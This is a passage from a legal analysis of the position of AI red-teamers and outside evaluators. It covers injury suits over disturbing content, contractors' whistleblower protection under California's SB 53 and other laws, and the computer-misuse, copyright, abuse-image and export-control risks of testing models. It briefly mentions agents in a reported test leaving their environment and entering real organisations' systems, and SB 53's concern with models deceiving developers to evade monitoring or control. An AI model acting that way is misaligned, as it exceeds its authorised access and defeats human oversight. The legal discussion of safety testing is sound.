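A platform worker who is a genuine contractor has no agency insurance policy to claim on. She could sue both the platform and the developer, but the developer may never have dealt with her. Her case against the developer would be stronger if it had written the instructions or forbidden the platform to tell workers what they would see.

### The injury suit against Scale AI

*Schuster v. Scale AI*, filed in federal court in Northern California on 17 January 2025, concerns this kind of work. Six people who worked through Scale's Outlier platform allege that the work caused them depression, anxiety and PTSD. One plaintiff, from Texas, says Scale told her to find a picture for the category "Sex Related Crimes". She chose a picture of a woman tied with rope and had to write prompts asking how to hurt the woman, according to ClassAction.org's *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action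 Lawsuit Over Allegedly ‘Constant’ Exposure*. Another plaintiff says she answered messages from people who wanted to end their lives.

The plaintiffs allege that Scale didn't warn them about the material when it hired them, ignored their requests for psychological help, and retaliated against some who complained. Scale disputes the suit. A Scale spokesperson told Inc. (*Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to ‘Depraved’ Content*) that some of the company's safety projects involve sensitive material, but that it doesn't accept projects that may include child sexual abuse material.

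The plaintiffs are suing for negligence and for violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. Only the negligence claim could compensate them for their injuries, because the Unfair Competition Law allows court orders and the return of money but not damages for an illness. *Tasked with Troubling Content*, a note for employers by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, describes the case as pending and reports no decision on whether Scale owed its workers a duty of care.

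Scale classified the members of the proposed class as independent contractors. It could try to escape the negligence claim by arguing that they were employees, but that would contradict its defence in the wage cases and raise the question of whether it had insured them. Scale's $12.5 million wage settlement covers unpaid wages and expenses, and King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* describes the injury suit as separate. The settlement still awaited final court approval on 17 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026).

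### Facebook's moderators in the United States and Kenya

Selena Scola moderated content for Facebook as an employee of a staffing company, Pro Unlimited. In 2018 she sued Facebook in California, alleging that it had kept control over the work and that its careless use of that control had caused her PTSD. In 2020 Facebook agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $52 million to more than 10,000 people who had moderated its content through outside companies in four states.

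Everyone in the group was to receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim more. The settlement averaged less than $5,200 per person before legal fees, which would not replace many months of lost wages. Facebook also agreed to changes at its contractors, including access to counselling and tools that mute videos or show them in black and white. Because the case settled, no court decided whether Facebook owed the moderators a duty of care. The settlement therefore doesn't bind a judge in a red-teamer's case, though it is a useful precedent for negotiators.

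Kenyan courts have ruled that moderators' lawsuits against Facebook's parent company, Meta, can proceed. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi as an employee of the outsourcing company Sama, sued both companies in 2022 over his working conditions and the trauma he said they caused. Meta argued that it didn't employ him and that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company. The employment court refused to remove Meta from the case in February 2023. It reached a similar decision that April in a suit by more than 180 moderators who had lost their jobs, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases in September 2024.

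These rulings allowed the cases against Meta to proceed but did not decide whether Meta had harmed anyone. They matter to red-teamers outside the United States because a claim against a local contractor may be worth little if the contractor has closed or has no money. A Kenyan red-teamer working for an American developer through an outsourcing company could cite them to keep the developer in the case. In a California case, the developer would rely on *Privette*.

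### Safeguards, and whether they work

Most proposed safeguards begin with a warning, but *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), a study of how to disclose risks to crowdworkers, reports that platforms give them few built-in ways to anticipate or avoid harmful tasks. Workers, platforms and task designers also disagree about how to communicate the risk. A specific warning, such as "you will write 40 requests for help with a murder", is much more informative than "sensitive content".

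A warning is more useful when people can refuse. In *Going PLACES* (2026), a project in which students red-teamed image generators, the organisers explained the risk in person, listed sources of psychological support, and let students leave at any time without consequences. Paid workers rarely have that much freedom, because even a platform that never punishes refusals may have no other tasks for them. Paying workers for tasks they stop halfway would make it easier to opt out.

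Pendse and colleagues suggest limiting exposure to disturbing material, as war photographers do when they treat it like radiation. Managers could rotate people between projects so that nobody works on violence all the time. The researchers also borrow "de-roling" from actors, who use small rituals to leave a character behind. A remote red-teamer might keep a separate username for playing attackers and log out of it when she finishes.

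Red-teamers are often formally offered counselling, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that they may avoid it because of stigma, performance targets or fear for their jobs. At one red-teaming event nobody used the on-call therapists. The organisers took this as a sign that the event was safe, but participants may not have wanted to ask for help. Confidentiality is another obstacle. OpenAI's published contract excerpts define whatever a tester produces as confidential, so on a literal reading she might need permission to tell a therapist what she wrote. A one-line exception for health professionals would fix this.

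There is little evidence that safeguards work, and none that they prevent illness in red-teamers. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) found that greyscale images reduced the emotional impact on working content reviewers, while fully blurred images made the job difficult. Greyscale can't help someone who reads text. Group discussion is also unproven, and a Cochrane review of medical trials found that a single debriefing session after a traumatic event did not prevent PTSD. Regular conversations among colleagues are different and may well help, but somebody should test them before companies rely on them.

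Companies have a reason not to monitor red-teamers' well-being. Gillespie and colleagues point out that doing so can increase an employer's liability if the results are very bad. In a negligence suit, a survey showing that half the team had nightmares could prove that the company knew of the danger. This matters less to an employer with workers' compensation insurance, which generally pays whether or not the employer knew. It matters more to a platform whose red-teamers are all contractors, because workers' compensation generally doesn't cover them.

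## Are contractors protected when they report a danger?

A tester may discover that a model, or the way its developer handles it, endangers other people. In California, independent contractors who report such a danger to the authorities generally have no legal protection against losing their work. State legislators twice considered protecting them.

### How California's protection narrowed

In 2024, the California Legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the most powerful AI models. Its whistleblower provisions defined "employee" to include contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the models' risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models and lacked a firm empirical basis. He did not object to how broadly it protected whistleblowers.

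Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began with almost the same definition. AGORA's copy, *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), counts as employees "contractors or subcontractors and unpaid advisors" who assessed, managed or addressed the risk. But the draft defined a contractor as "a firm, corporation, partnership, or association", together with some of its managers, which leaves out a virologist who works alone. She would have had to persuade a court that legislators who protected unpaid advisers can't have meant to exclude paid ones.

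By July 2025 the bill prohibited large developers from using a contract or policy to stop outside risk assessors or their staff from reporting a catastrophic risk to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the July hearing. Unlike the parallel clause for employees, this clause did not prohibit retaliation.

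Amendments in early September removed contractors from the bill, along with the clause on outside assessors. According to the committee's analysis for its September hearing, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the whistleblower provisions no longer protected "third parties, such as red-teamers or auditors". Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

### Arguments over the change

It is unclear who asked for the change. Wiener told San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to name the people and organisations involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had worried about bad publicity and the loss of proprietary information. He believed that protecting too many people would lead more of them to use the law unfairly against companies.

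Trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet objected to the whistleblower provisions as a whole. They argued that California already protected employees who reported illegal conduct, and that a special rule for one industry would cause confusion. They also considered "specific and substantial danger" too subjective a standard for research, where experts often disagree about what is risky.

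Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to exclude contractors. SB 53 protects reports to government and within the company, but not to the press. It also exempts whistleblower reports from the state's public records law. The Attorney General may share these reports with other parts of government, but must first strongly consider the risk to trade secrets. Even under the earlier drafts, a contractor who gave a model's design to a journalist would have had no protection.

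Gandhi's point about numbers is stronger. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to San Francisco Public Press, and if thousands of platform workers could file reports, investigators might struggle to find the serious ones. But the early draft protected only contractors who worked on the risks, which would have excluded most data workers.

Supporters of wider protection said it would benefit the public as well as whistleblowers. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers in the technology industry, called the narrowing "concerning". San Francisco Public Press reported that the expert group Newsom convened after his veto had recommended protecting contractors and third parties too.

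The Legislature's reasons for protecting employees also apply to outside evaluators. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) argued that most government bodies lack the expertise to assess AI models without inside information. The bill's sponsors told the committee that researchers and engineers would probably be the first to know of a serious risk, but that their contracts might prevent them from reporting it. Developers hire outside evaluators to find such risks, and make them sign confidentiality agreements before they start.

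### The two tiers of SB 53

SB 53 protects employees in two tiers, depending on what they report. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, lets any employee report a suspected violation of law. This now includes violations of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a large developer skips a test that its framework requires, an engineer can report the omission as a violation of state law, whereas before SB 53 it might only have been a broken company promise.

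A smaller group of employees can also report dangers that break no law. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "covered employee" as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team. Courts may have to decide how broadly it applies.

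A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property

The harm must come from a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

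Suppose a safety researcher at a frontier developer finds that a model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. She can report it even if no law prohibits the company from training such a model. If she finds that criminals could direct the model to attack hospital computers, her report probably falls outside this tier, because a human would be directing the model. A report that a chatbot might encourage hundreds of people to harm themselves, each on a different day, wouldn't qualify either.

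A covered employee can warn of a catastrophic risk before anything happens, and any employee can report a legal violation that has hurt nobody. San Francisco Public Press reported that the law generally protects employees only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. The statute doesn't support this reading. Most of the critical safety incidents it lists do involve harm, but the list determines who is a covered employee, not what she may report.

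Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, complained that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The law requires only reasonable cause, but an employee may still struggle to say whether a failure that has never happened would injure 40 people or 60, and she could lose her job over the answer. LawAI expects the threshold to discourage reports.

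### What a protected employee can win

SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. Once a covered employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the developer must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter her colleagues from speaking up. The order remains in force during an appeal. If she wins, the court can make the developer pay her reasonable attorney's fees.

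Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously within the company, update those who do every month, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An employee needs only a good-faith belief in the danger to use this channel, but she needs reasonable cause for that belief to be protected from retaliation. LawAI notes that an employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her.

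How much money she could recover is less certain. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicts litigation over remedies. Section 1105 of the Labor Code preserves an employee's right to damages, but only for violations of the chapter that contains section 1102.5, and SB 53's protections are in a new chapter. LawAI nevertheless expects successful whistleblowers to be entitled to damages.

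The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation. A large frontier developer has annual revenue above $500 million by definition, so the maximum fine for one act is less than 0.002% of its annual revenue. A court order to reinstate the employee would probably worry the company more.

### What outside testers can rely on in California

A misclassified red-teamer may have more protection than her contract suggests. The ABC test determines who is an employee throughout the Labor Code, including its whistleblower provisions. If she is a platform's employee under the test, section 1102.5 protects her against that platform. To sue the developer, she would have to show that it employed her too. LawAI suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts might succeed with such an argument. But she might not find out whether she was right until she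 had lost the work and sued.

An evaluation organisation's employees are more clearly protected against retaliation by their own employer. If an engineer at a California nonprofit discovers that a developer has published a false claim about its safety tests and reports this to the Attorney General, the nonprofit can't lawfully punish her for it. In *McVeigh v. Recology* (2013), a California appeals court held that section 1102.5 can protect reports about wrongdoing by someone other than the employer.

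The developer can still end the nonprofit's contract or decline to renew it, because the nonprofit is not its employee. In *Sistare-Meyer v. YMCA* (1997), a California appeals court held that an independent contractor could not bring the claim that employees can bring when a dismissal violates public policy. The nonprofit could enforce the notice period in its contract, but a developer that gives proper notice doesn't usually need a good reason to end the contract.

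This makes the engineer's protection much less useful. If the nonprofit loses access to the developer's models because of her report, her colleagues may lose their project. Her managers can't dismiss her for reporting, but they have a strong reason to persuade her not to. If the contract gives the developer a say over staff, it might also withdraw its approval of her, and the nonprofit would have to find her other work.

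SB 53 probably doesn't protect a contractor who assesses the risk of critical safety incidents. The Legislature removed contractors and outside assessors from the bill, and its own committee said the final version didn't protect auditors or red-teamers. LawAI reads the Act as offering evaluators no protection from retaliation, even if they help with a government investigation. The contractor could argue that she is a covered employee, because her work fits the Act's definition and the definition doesn't specify whose employee she must be. The Act also tells courts to interpret it liberally, but a court would probably give more weight to the legislative history.

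Outside testers can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, which accepts reports from the public. But being able to report doesn't protect them from losing work for doing so.

### Protection elsewhere

Other laws protect more kinds of tester. The table covers reports to government. "Individual contractor" means a person who sells their own services, not an evaluation organisation.

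| Law | Whom it protects | Can they report a danger that breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees | No |
| California SB 53, additional tier | Covered employees | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic |
| New York Labor Law section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors who aren't employers themselves | Yes, if it is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
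| New York RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027 | Relies on section 740 | As under section 740 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 | Would protect employees and individual contractors | Yes, in some cases |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act from August 2026 | Workers, self-employed contractors, and people who work for contractors and suppliers | No, it covers breaches of EU law |
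| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees and a wider group of workers, including many agency workers | Yes, if it endangers anyone's health or safety |

New York extended section 740 to individual contractors in 2022. A virologist in Brooklyn who tests a model for a New York company could be protected when she reports a serious danger, without having to predict more than 50 casualties. She must usually try to tell the company first, though not if the danger is imminent and serious. She may lose this protection if she hires an assistant, because she would then be an employer. Section 740 doesn't protect evaluation organisations.

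New York's existing whistleblower law, section 740, already covers individual contractors, so it makes little difference to them whether the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, adds its own protections. A California Assembly committee described the Act as protecting both employees and contractors, but San Francisco Public Press reported that the Act, as signed, would rely on the existing law.

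The federal bill, introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, would give contractors in every state some protection. It would cover reports of violations of federal law, failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers, and security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. Testers can't rely on it unless it becomes law.

The EU directive does the most to protect evaluation organisations. It covers people who work under the direction of a company's contractors, as well as organisations connected with the whistleblower through work. Among other reprisals, it prohibits the early cancellation of a contract for services. If an evaluator's employee in Paris reports that a developer has broken the AI Act, the developer may not respond by cancelling the evaluator's contract.

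The EU directive protects only whistleblowers who report a breach of EU law, so reporting an alarming but lawful capability doesn't qualify. Protection also depends on how each country has written the directive into national law, and an evaluator in San Francisco may struggle to show that European law governs its contract. But the directive shows that legislators can protect an outside firm from retaliation without treating it as an employee. It also protects relatives who have a work connection to the whistleblower. SB 53 has no similar protection for families, which LawAI considers a particular problem in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI.

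### When a confidentiality agreement can't stop a report

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting catastrophic risks or making reports under section 1102.5. Contractors have to rely on other rules, most of which concern illegal conduct.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects individuals from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act requires employers to mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements, including those with individual contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from that person under the Act.

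The immunity protects individuals but not organisations, and only against trade secret claims. A developer could still sue a tester for breaking a promise in her contract. She could argue that the public interest in exposing illegal conduct makes the promise unenforceable, but a court would have to balance that interest against the developer's.

A tester who suspects securities fraud has stronger protection. Rule 21F-17 of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibits anyone from impeding an individual from communicating with the agency about a possible violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule isn't limited to employees. If a developer gave investors false results from a safety test, the red-teamer who ran the test could tell the SEC despite her contract. The rule wouldn't help her if the developer had described the danger to investors honestly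 and released the model anyway.

Section 47 of California's Civil Code also gives a broad privilege to communications meant to prompt an official investigation. The privilege can protect a contractor from many claims over what she told an agency, but it doesn't always defeat a claim for breach of contract. In *Wentland v. Wass* (2005), a California appeals court held that this depends on whether applying the privilege would serve its purpose in the particular case, so a tester may not know before she reports whether she is protected from a contract claim.

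In the EU, a whistleblower who meets the directive's conditions isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the wrongdoing. The UK's Employment Rights Act makes a contract term void to the extent that it prevents a worker from making a protected disclosure.

Contracts can discourage reports even when a court wouldn't enforce them. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a U.S. Senate committee in 2024 that departing employees risked losing all their equity unless they agreed not to criticise the company and to keep the agreement secret. OpenAI had told former employees in May of that year that it wouldn't enforce those terms, but until then some had good reason to fear losing a lot of money if they spoke out. Contractors have no equity to lose, but they may fear that reporting a danger will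 lose them their next assignment.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed this was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to the dismissed employees and third parties. He feared the company would cut corners on safety as a result.

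OpenAI disputed this characterisation, saying it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to embedding them. A month later it announced its four agreements to embed assessors.

Both accounts could describe the same conduct, because an employee can break a policy on sensitive information by telling an evaluator too much. Talking to evaluators was part of Korbak's job, since he had been the technical contact for two of them. The public evidence doesn't settle the important facts: what he and Balesni shared, whether they had permission, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar disclosures before.

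Even if the two men are right about OpenAI's motive, California's whistleblower laws may not help them. SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, a superior, or a fellow covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list outside evaluators. Section 1102.5 similarly covers reports to government agencies and to people within the employer's organisation who can deal with a violation. But it also prohibits an employer from punishing someone because it thinks she may go to the government. An employee punished for talking to an evaluator could therefore have a claim if she had evidence that the company feared she would go to the government next.

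New York's section 740 protects disclosures to supervisors and public bodies, and the federal bill would protect reports to government and within the company. The EU directive lets a company appoint an outsider to run its internal reporting channel, so a report to an evaluator could qualify if the developer had appointed the evaluator to do this. Otherwise, the directive would not normally cover a private conversation with an evaluator.

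UK law is the most promising for an employee who talks to an evaluator. A worker can sometimes make a protected disclosure to someone outside both the company and the government if she reasonably believes it is substantially true, isn't acting for personal gain, and is acting reasonably in the circumstances by telling that person. She must also meet one other condition, such as having already told her employer or reasonably expecting retaliation if she did. A safety researcher in London whose managers had ignored her warning might have legal protection if she took it to an evaluator bound by confidentiality. If she did the same in San Francisco, her employer could probably dismiss her for it.

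## When does testing a model break the law, and whom does permission cover?

A tester can break the law before she has anything to report. Red-teamers try to get past barriers and obtain forbidden material, which several criminal statutes prohibit. Some of these statutes apply only to people who act without the owner's permission, so testing with the developer's consent doesn't violate them. Others protect children, national security or the owners of other computers, and a developer can't waive them by contract.

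### Terms of service and computer-misuse law

Attacking a public chatbot usually breaks the user's contract with its developer. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much ordinary safety research, including attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Breaking these terms isn't in itself a crime, but the developer can close the account or sue for breach of contract, although it would recover little unless it could prove a loss. A hired tester's contract can waive the terms for her project, but the waiver may not cover what she does on her personal account in her own time.

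The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. The developer decides who may use its own servers, so a tester who stays within the developer's permission doesn't commit this offence. Companies can also sue under the Act, generally if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

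Sending a forbidden prompt is probably not a federal crime, even without special permission. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The US Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, and he was entitled to use the database. A researcher who types a prohibited request into her own account is in a similar position. But the Court left open whether a contract can close part of a computer to someone or only a technical barrier can, and it is unclear whether a safeguard that blocks an answer counts as a technical barrier.

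State laws add some risk. California's Penal Code has its own computer-misuse offences, which depend on whether the person acted "without permission". Consent is also decisive under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems.

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. As Longpre and colleagues quote it, the policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. The policy is useful reassurance, but the department can change it, and it doesn't stop state prosecutors from bringing charges or developers from suing. A model's racist answer also may not count as a "security flaw". Longpre and colleagues extend the definition to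 safety research in general, but prosecutors don't have to follow them.

### The refused copyright exemption

Researchers also worried about the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Section 1201 prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Bypassing such a measure counts as circumvention only if the copyright owner hasn't authorized it, so a developer can permit it for software it owns.

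Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from this rule. In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. The bug-bounty company HackerOne, an industry group called the Hacking Policy Council and several academics asked that it also cover research into other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer-crime section stressed the value of such research, and the federal telecommunications agency, NTIA, supported enabling it. Opponents included the licensing bodies for DVD and Blu-ray encryption, which objected that the exemption could reach any disc player with AI in it and that the researchers hadn't shown which technical barriers they needed to circumvent.

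In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights accepted that the research was important and probably didn't infringe copyright, but recommended refusing the exemption. The researchers had complained about compulsory accounts, limits on the number of queries, and filters. The Register concluded that these obstacles came from the companies' control of their own services, and that the research was unlikely to fall under section 1201. An exemption would not have stopped the companies from closing accounts. She also pointed out that the proposed wording on circumvention authorised by the system operator was unnecessary, because nobody with that authorisation needs an exemption. The Librarian adopted her recommendation in full.

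The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasoning good news because the Office had confirmed that common AI research techniques alone don't violate section 1201. The Center helped set up the Hacking Policy Council, so it had some reason to look for a victory in the refusal, but its reading is fair. A researcher accused of circumvention can now cite the Register's analysis, though it doesn't bind a judge and it concerned online services rather than AI built into devices. Researchers who look for conventional security flaws have firmer protection because an existing exemption covers them.

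The Register also noted that outside research had concentrated on Meta's open models. Anyone could download these and test them on their own computer without the risk of a company closing their account.

### Subcontractors and the limits of permission

Permission given to a firm doesn't automatically cover everyone the firm hires. Suppose a developer gives an evaluation organisation ten accounts for its "personnel", and the organisation brings in a freelance hacker. If the contract defines personnel to include subcontractors, the developer has authorised her. If it requires written approval for each person, she isn't authorised until the developer approves her in writing. If the contract does neither, she could argue that a firm hired to test a model may use ordinary helpers, while the developer could reply that its screening and confidentiality rules show that it cared who had access.

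In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), former employees of a recruitment firm entered its database using the password of a current employee, who had agreed to share it. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the man behind the scheme because only the firm could authorise access, and it had withdrawn the former employees' permission. An evaluator that lends its login to an unapproved subcontractor could expose her to a similar charge. Because the CFAA punishes intentional unauthorised access, she would have a good defence if she honestly believed the evaluator was allowed to bring her in, and she would be safer still with a copy of the contract clause allowing it.

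If a contractor exceeds the agreed scope, the consequences depend on which limit she crosses. Suppose her contract lets her attack a test copy of the model with at most 1,000 queries an hour. If she sends 2,000, she has broken the contract and may lose her fee, but she probably hasn't committed a crime. If she finds a working password in the model's output and uses it to open customer records, she has entered a part of the system that was closed to her, which can be an offence under the CFAA. The CFAA also makes it a separate offence to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, and permission to enter a system doesn't cover damaging it.

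A developer can also withdraw permission before the work is finished. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same appeals court held that a company collecting data from Facebook with users' consent was no longer authorised to do so once Facebook had sent it a letter telling it to stop, even if the users still consented. A tester should stop when the developer tells her to, even if her login still works.

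A developer can't authorise access to somebody else's computer, because that decision belongs to the computer's owner. During Irregular's tests of Anthropic's models, agents entered the systems of three real organisations. If an agent left its test environment and entered a hospital's server, the developer's consent wouldn't cover that access. A tester who reasonably believed the environment was sealed can say that she never intended the access, but not if she saw the agent on the hospital's server and let it continue. The developer's own model may also run on rented machines, whose owner may have separate rules about security testing.

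In 2019, the sheriff of Dallas County, Iowa, had two security testers arrested for burglary although they had a letter from the state. The state's court administration had hired their company, Coalfire, to test security at several courthouses, including by breaking in at night, but one of the courthouses belonged to the county. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay the men $600,000. Although the case involved physical security rather than computers, it shows that testers can be arrested when their client and a property's owner disagree about who could give permission.

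### Abuse images in US law

A developer's consent does not exempt a contractor from laws against child sexual abuse material. A developer that asks a contractor to test whether its image generator will produce such material may be asking her to commit a serious crime, and it could also be liable for its own involvement.

The US federal definition of child pornography includes computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from real ones, and altered images of identifiable children. Under section 2252A of the criminal code, a defendant can answer most charges over a computer-generated image by proving that nobody used an actual child to make it, but this defence isn't available for images of an identifiable child. A tester may struggle to prove that no child was used, because she rarely knows whose pictures the model was trained on.

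Under Section 1466A, producing an obscene image of a child who doesn't exist carries a prison sentence of five to 20 years. For simple possession, both sections have a defence for someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This defence might help a red-teamer whose model unexpectedly produces such an image, if she doesn't show it to her manager first, but it wouldn't help someone whose job was to produce them.

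The US Constitution limits these laws, but it doesn't make testing legally safe. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that only appeared to show children. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man who had allegedly kept obscene AI-made images in his home, but let the charge of producing them stand. The government appealed the dismissal. A ruling about private possession at home would give little protection to a red-teamer who deliberately produces images on a company's servers.

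None of these federal provisions contains a general exception for safety testing. Prosecutors might well decline to charge a genuine tester, but she would be relying on their judgment, because the Justice Department's 2022 policy covers only the CFAA. State law can also apply. California, for example, extended its abuse-image offences to AI-made material from 2025.

### The UK's authorised testers

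UK law is stricter on synthetic images. The Protection of Children Act 1978 has covered realistic computer-made images, or "pseudo-photographs", since a 1994 amendment, according to Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Home Office minister Lord Hanson told the House of Lords in November 2025 that testers who create illegal images "could be liable to prosecution" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

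The 1978 Act already has a defence for someone who proves that she had to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A red-teamer could argue that testing prevents crime, but only as a defendant at trial. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) described the existing law as a serious obstacle. It warned that developers couldn't establish when their safeguards failed or verify that a fix had worked.

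Parliament responded with sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026. They allow a minister to make regulations that give a defence to people the government has authorised to test technology. The sections don't authorise anybody themselves, and a tester has no defence under the scheme until a minister makes the regulations with Parliament's approval.

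In England and Wales, the defence could cover the 12 provisions listed in the Act, which deal with abuse images, extreme pornography, sexual images of adults made or shared without their consent, and manuals for abusers. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lists. None of the lists includes terrorism or computer-misuse offences, so a red team that also wanted to test for terrorist manuals would need another legal basis.

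Authorisation will probably come with strict conditions. The UK government can change the conditions, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and charge testers fees to recover its costs. Regulations can also make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine. Parliament has to approve the regulations but not each authorisation. The government defends this as a way to add new testers quickly.

The Act does not specify whether it covers contractors. Its phrase "persons who are authorised" is wide enough for a minister to authorise an evaluation organisation or a self-employed expert directly. The UK government seems to have organisations in mind. Its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds and removes abuse images online. In *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules*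 (2025), the IWF likewise expected the defence to empower designated bodies, including itself.

It is less clear whether an organisation's authorisation would protect the people it hires. A company can test only through people, so an authorisation that excluded its employees would be useless. That argument is weaker for freelance testers and subcontractors. Elsewhere, the Act makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI tool designed to produce abuse images, but gives a defence to anyone "employed or engaged" by Ofcom, the communications regulator, or assisting it with online safety. A court could infer that Parliament mentions contractors when it wants to protect them. The regulations or the authorisation itself could settle the question in a sentence, and a contractor would be unwise to start testing before one of them does.

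The offence concerning image generators was not yet in force in August 2026. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the offence is aimed at offenders who adapt models to make abuse images and won't criminalise AI developers. A tester is still at risk, because the older image offences apply to any abuse images she produces. UK authorisation also won't protect her from prosecution in the United States, so a London evaluator that tests a model on a server in Virginia has to consider both countries' laws.

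### Export controls and nuclear information

Export controls can apply even if nothing leaves the country. Under US Commerce Department rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country and may require a government licence. The rules treat refugees with protected status and permanent residents like citizens.

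Suppose a developer sends controlled source code to an evaluation organisation in San Francisco, and one of the organisation's engineers is French. The contract may allow the whole team to read the code, but if export rules require a licence for France, the organisation can't show it to her without one that covers her. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, and companies can face civil penalties even for an honest mistake.

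Most testing involves no controlled technology. Someone who types questions into a chat window doesn't receive the model's source code, and the rules exclude published information. The risk is greater for embedded evaluators who read unreleased code. It is also greater for experts who ask a model how to produce a dangerous pathogen, because a detailed, unpublished method could be controlled technology.

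Governments can also restrict foreign testers case by case. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities considered them secure (cited in NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). In a letter published that month, the UK's AI Security Institute said no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). He added that a country relying on another's technology has to be realistic about how long such access will last. A developer that wants to stay on good terms with Washington may treat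 an instruction to withhold a model as if it were a published export rule.

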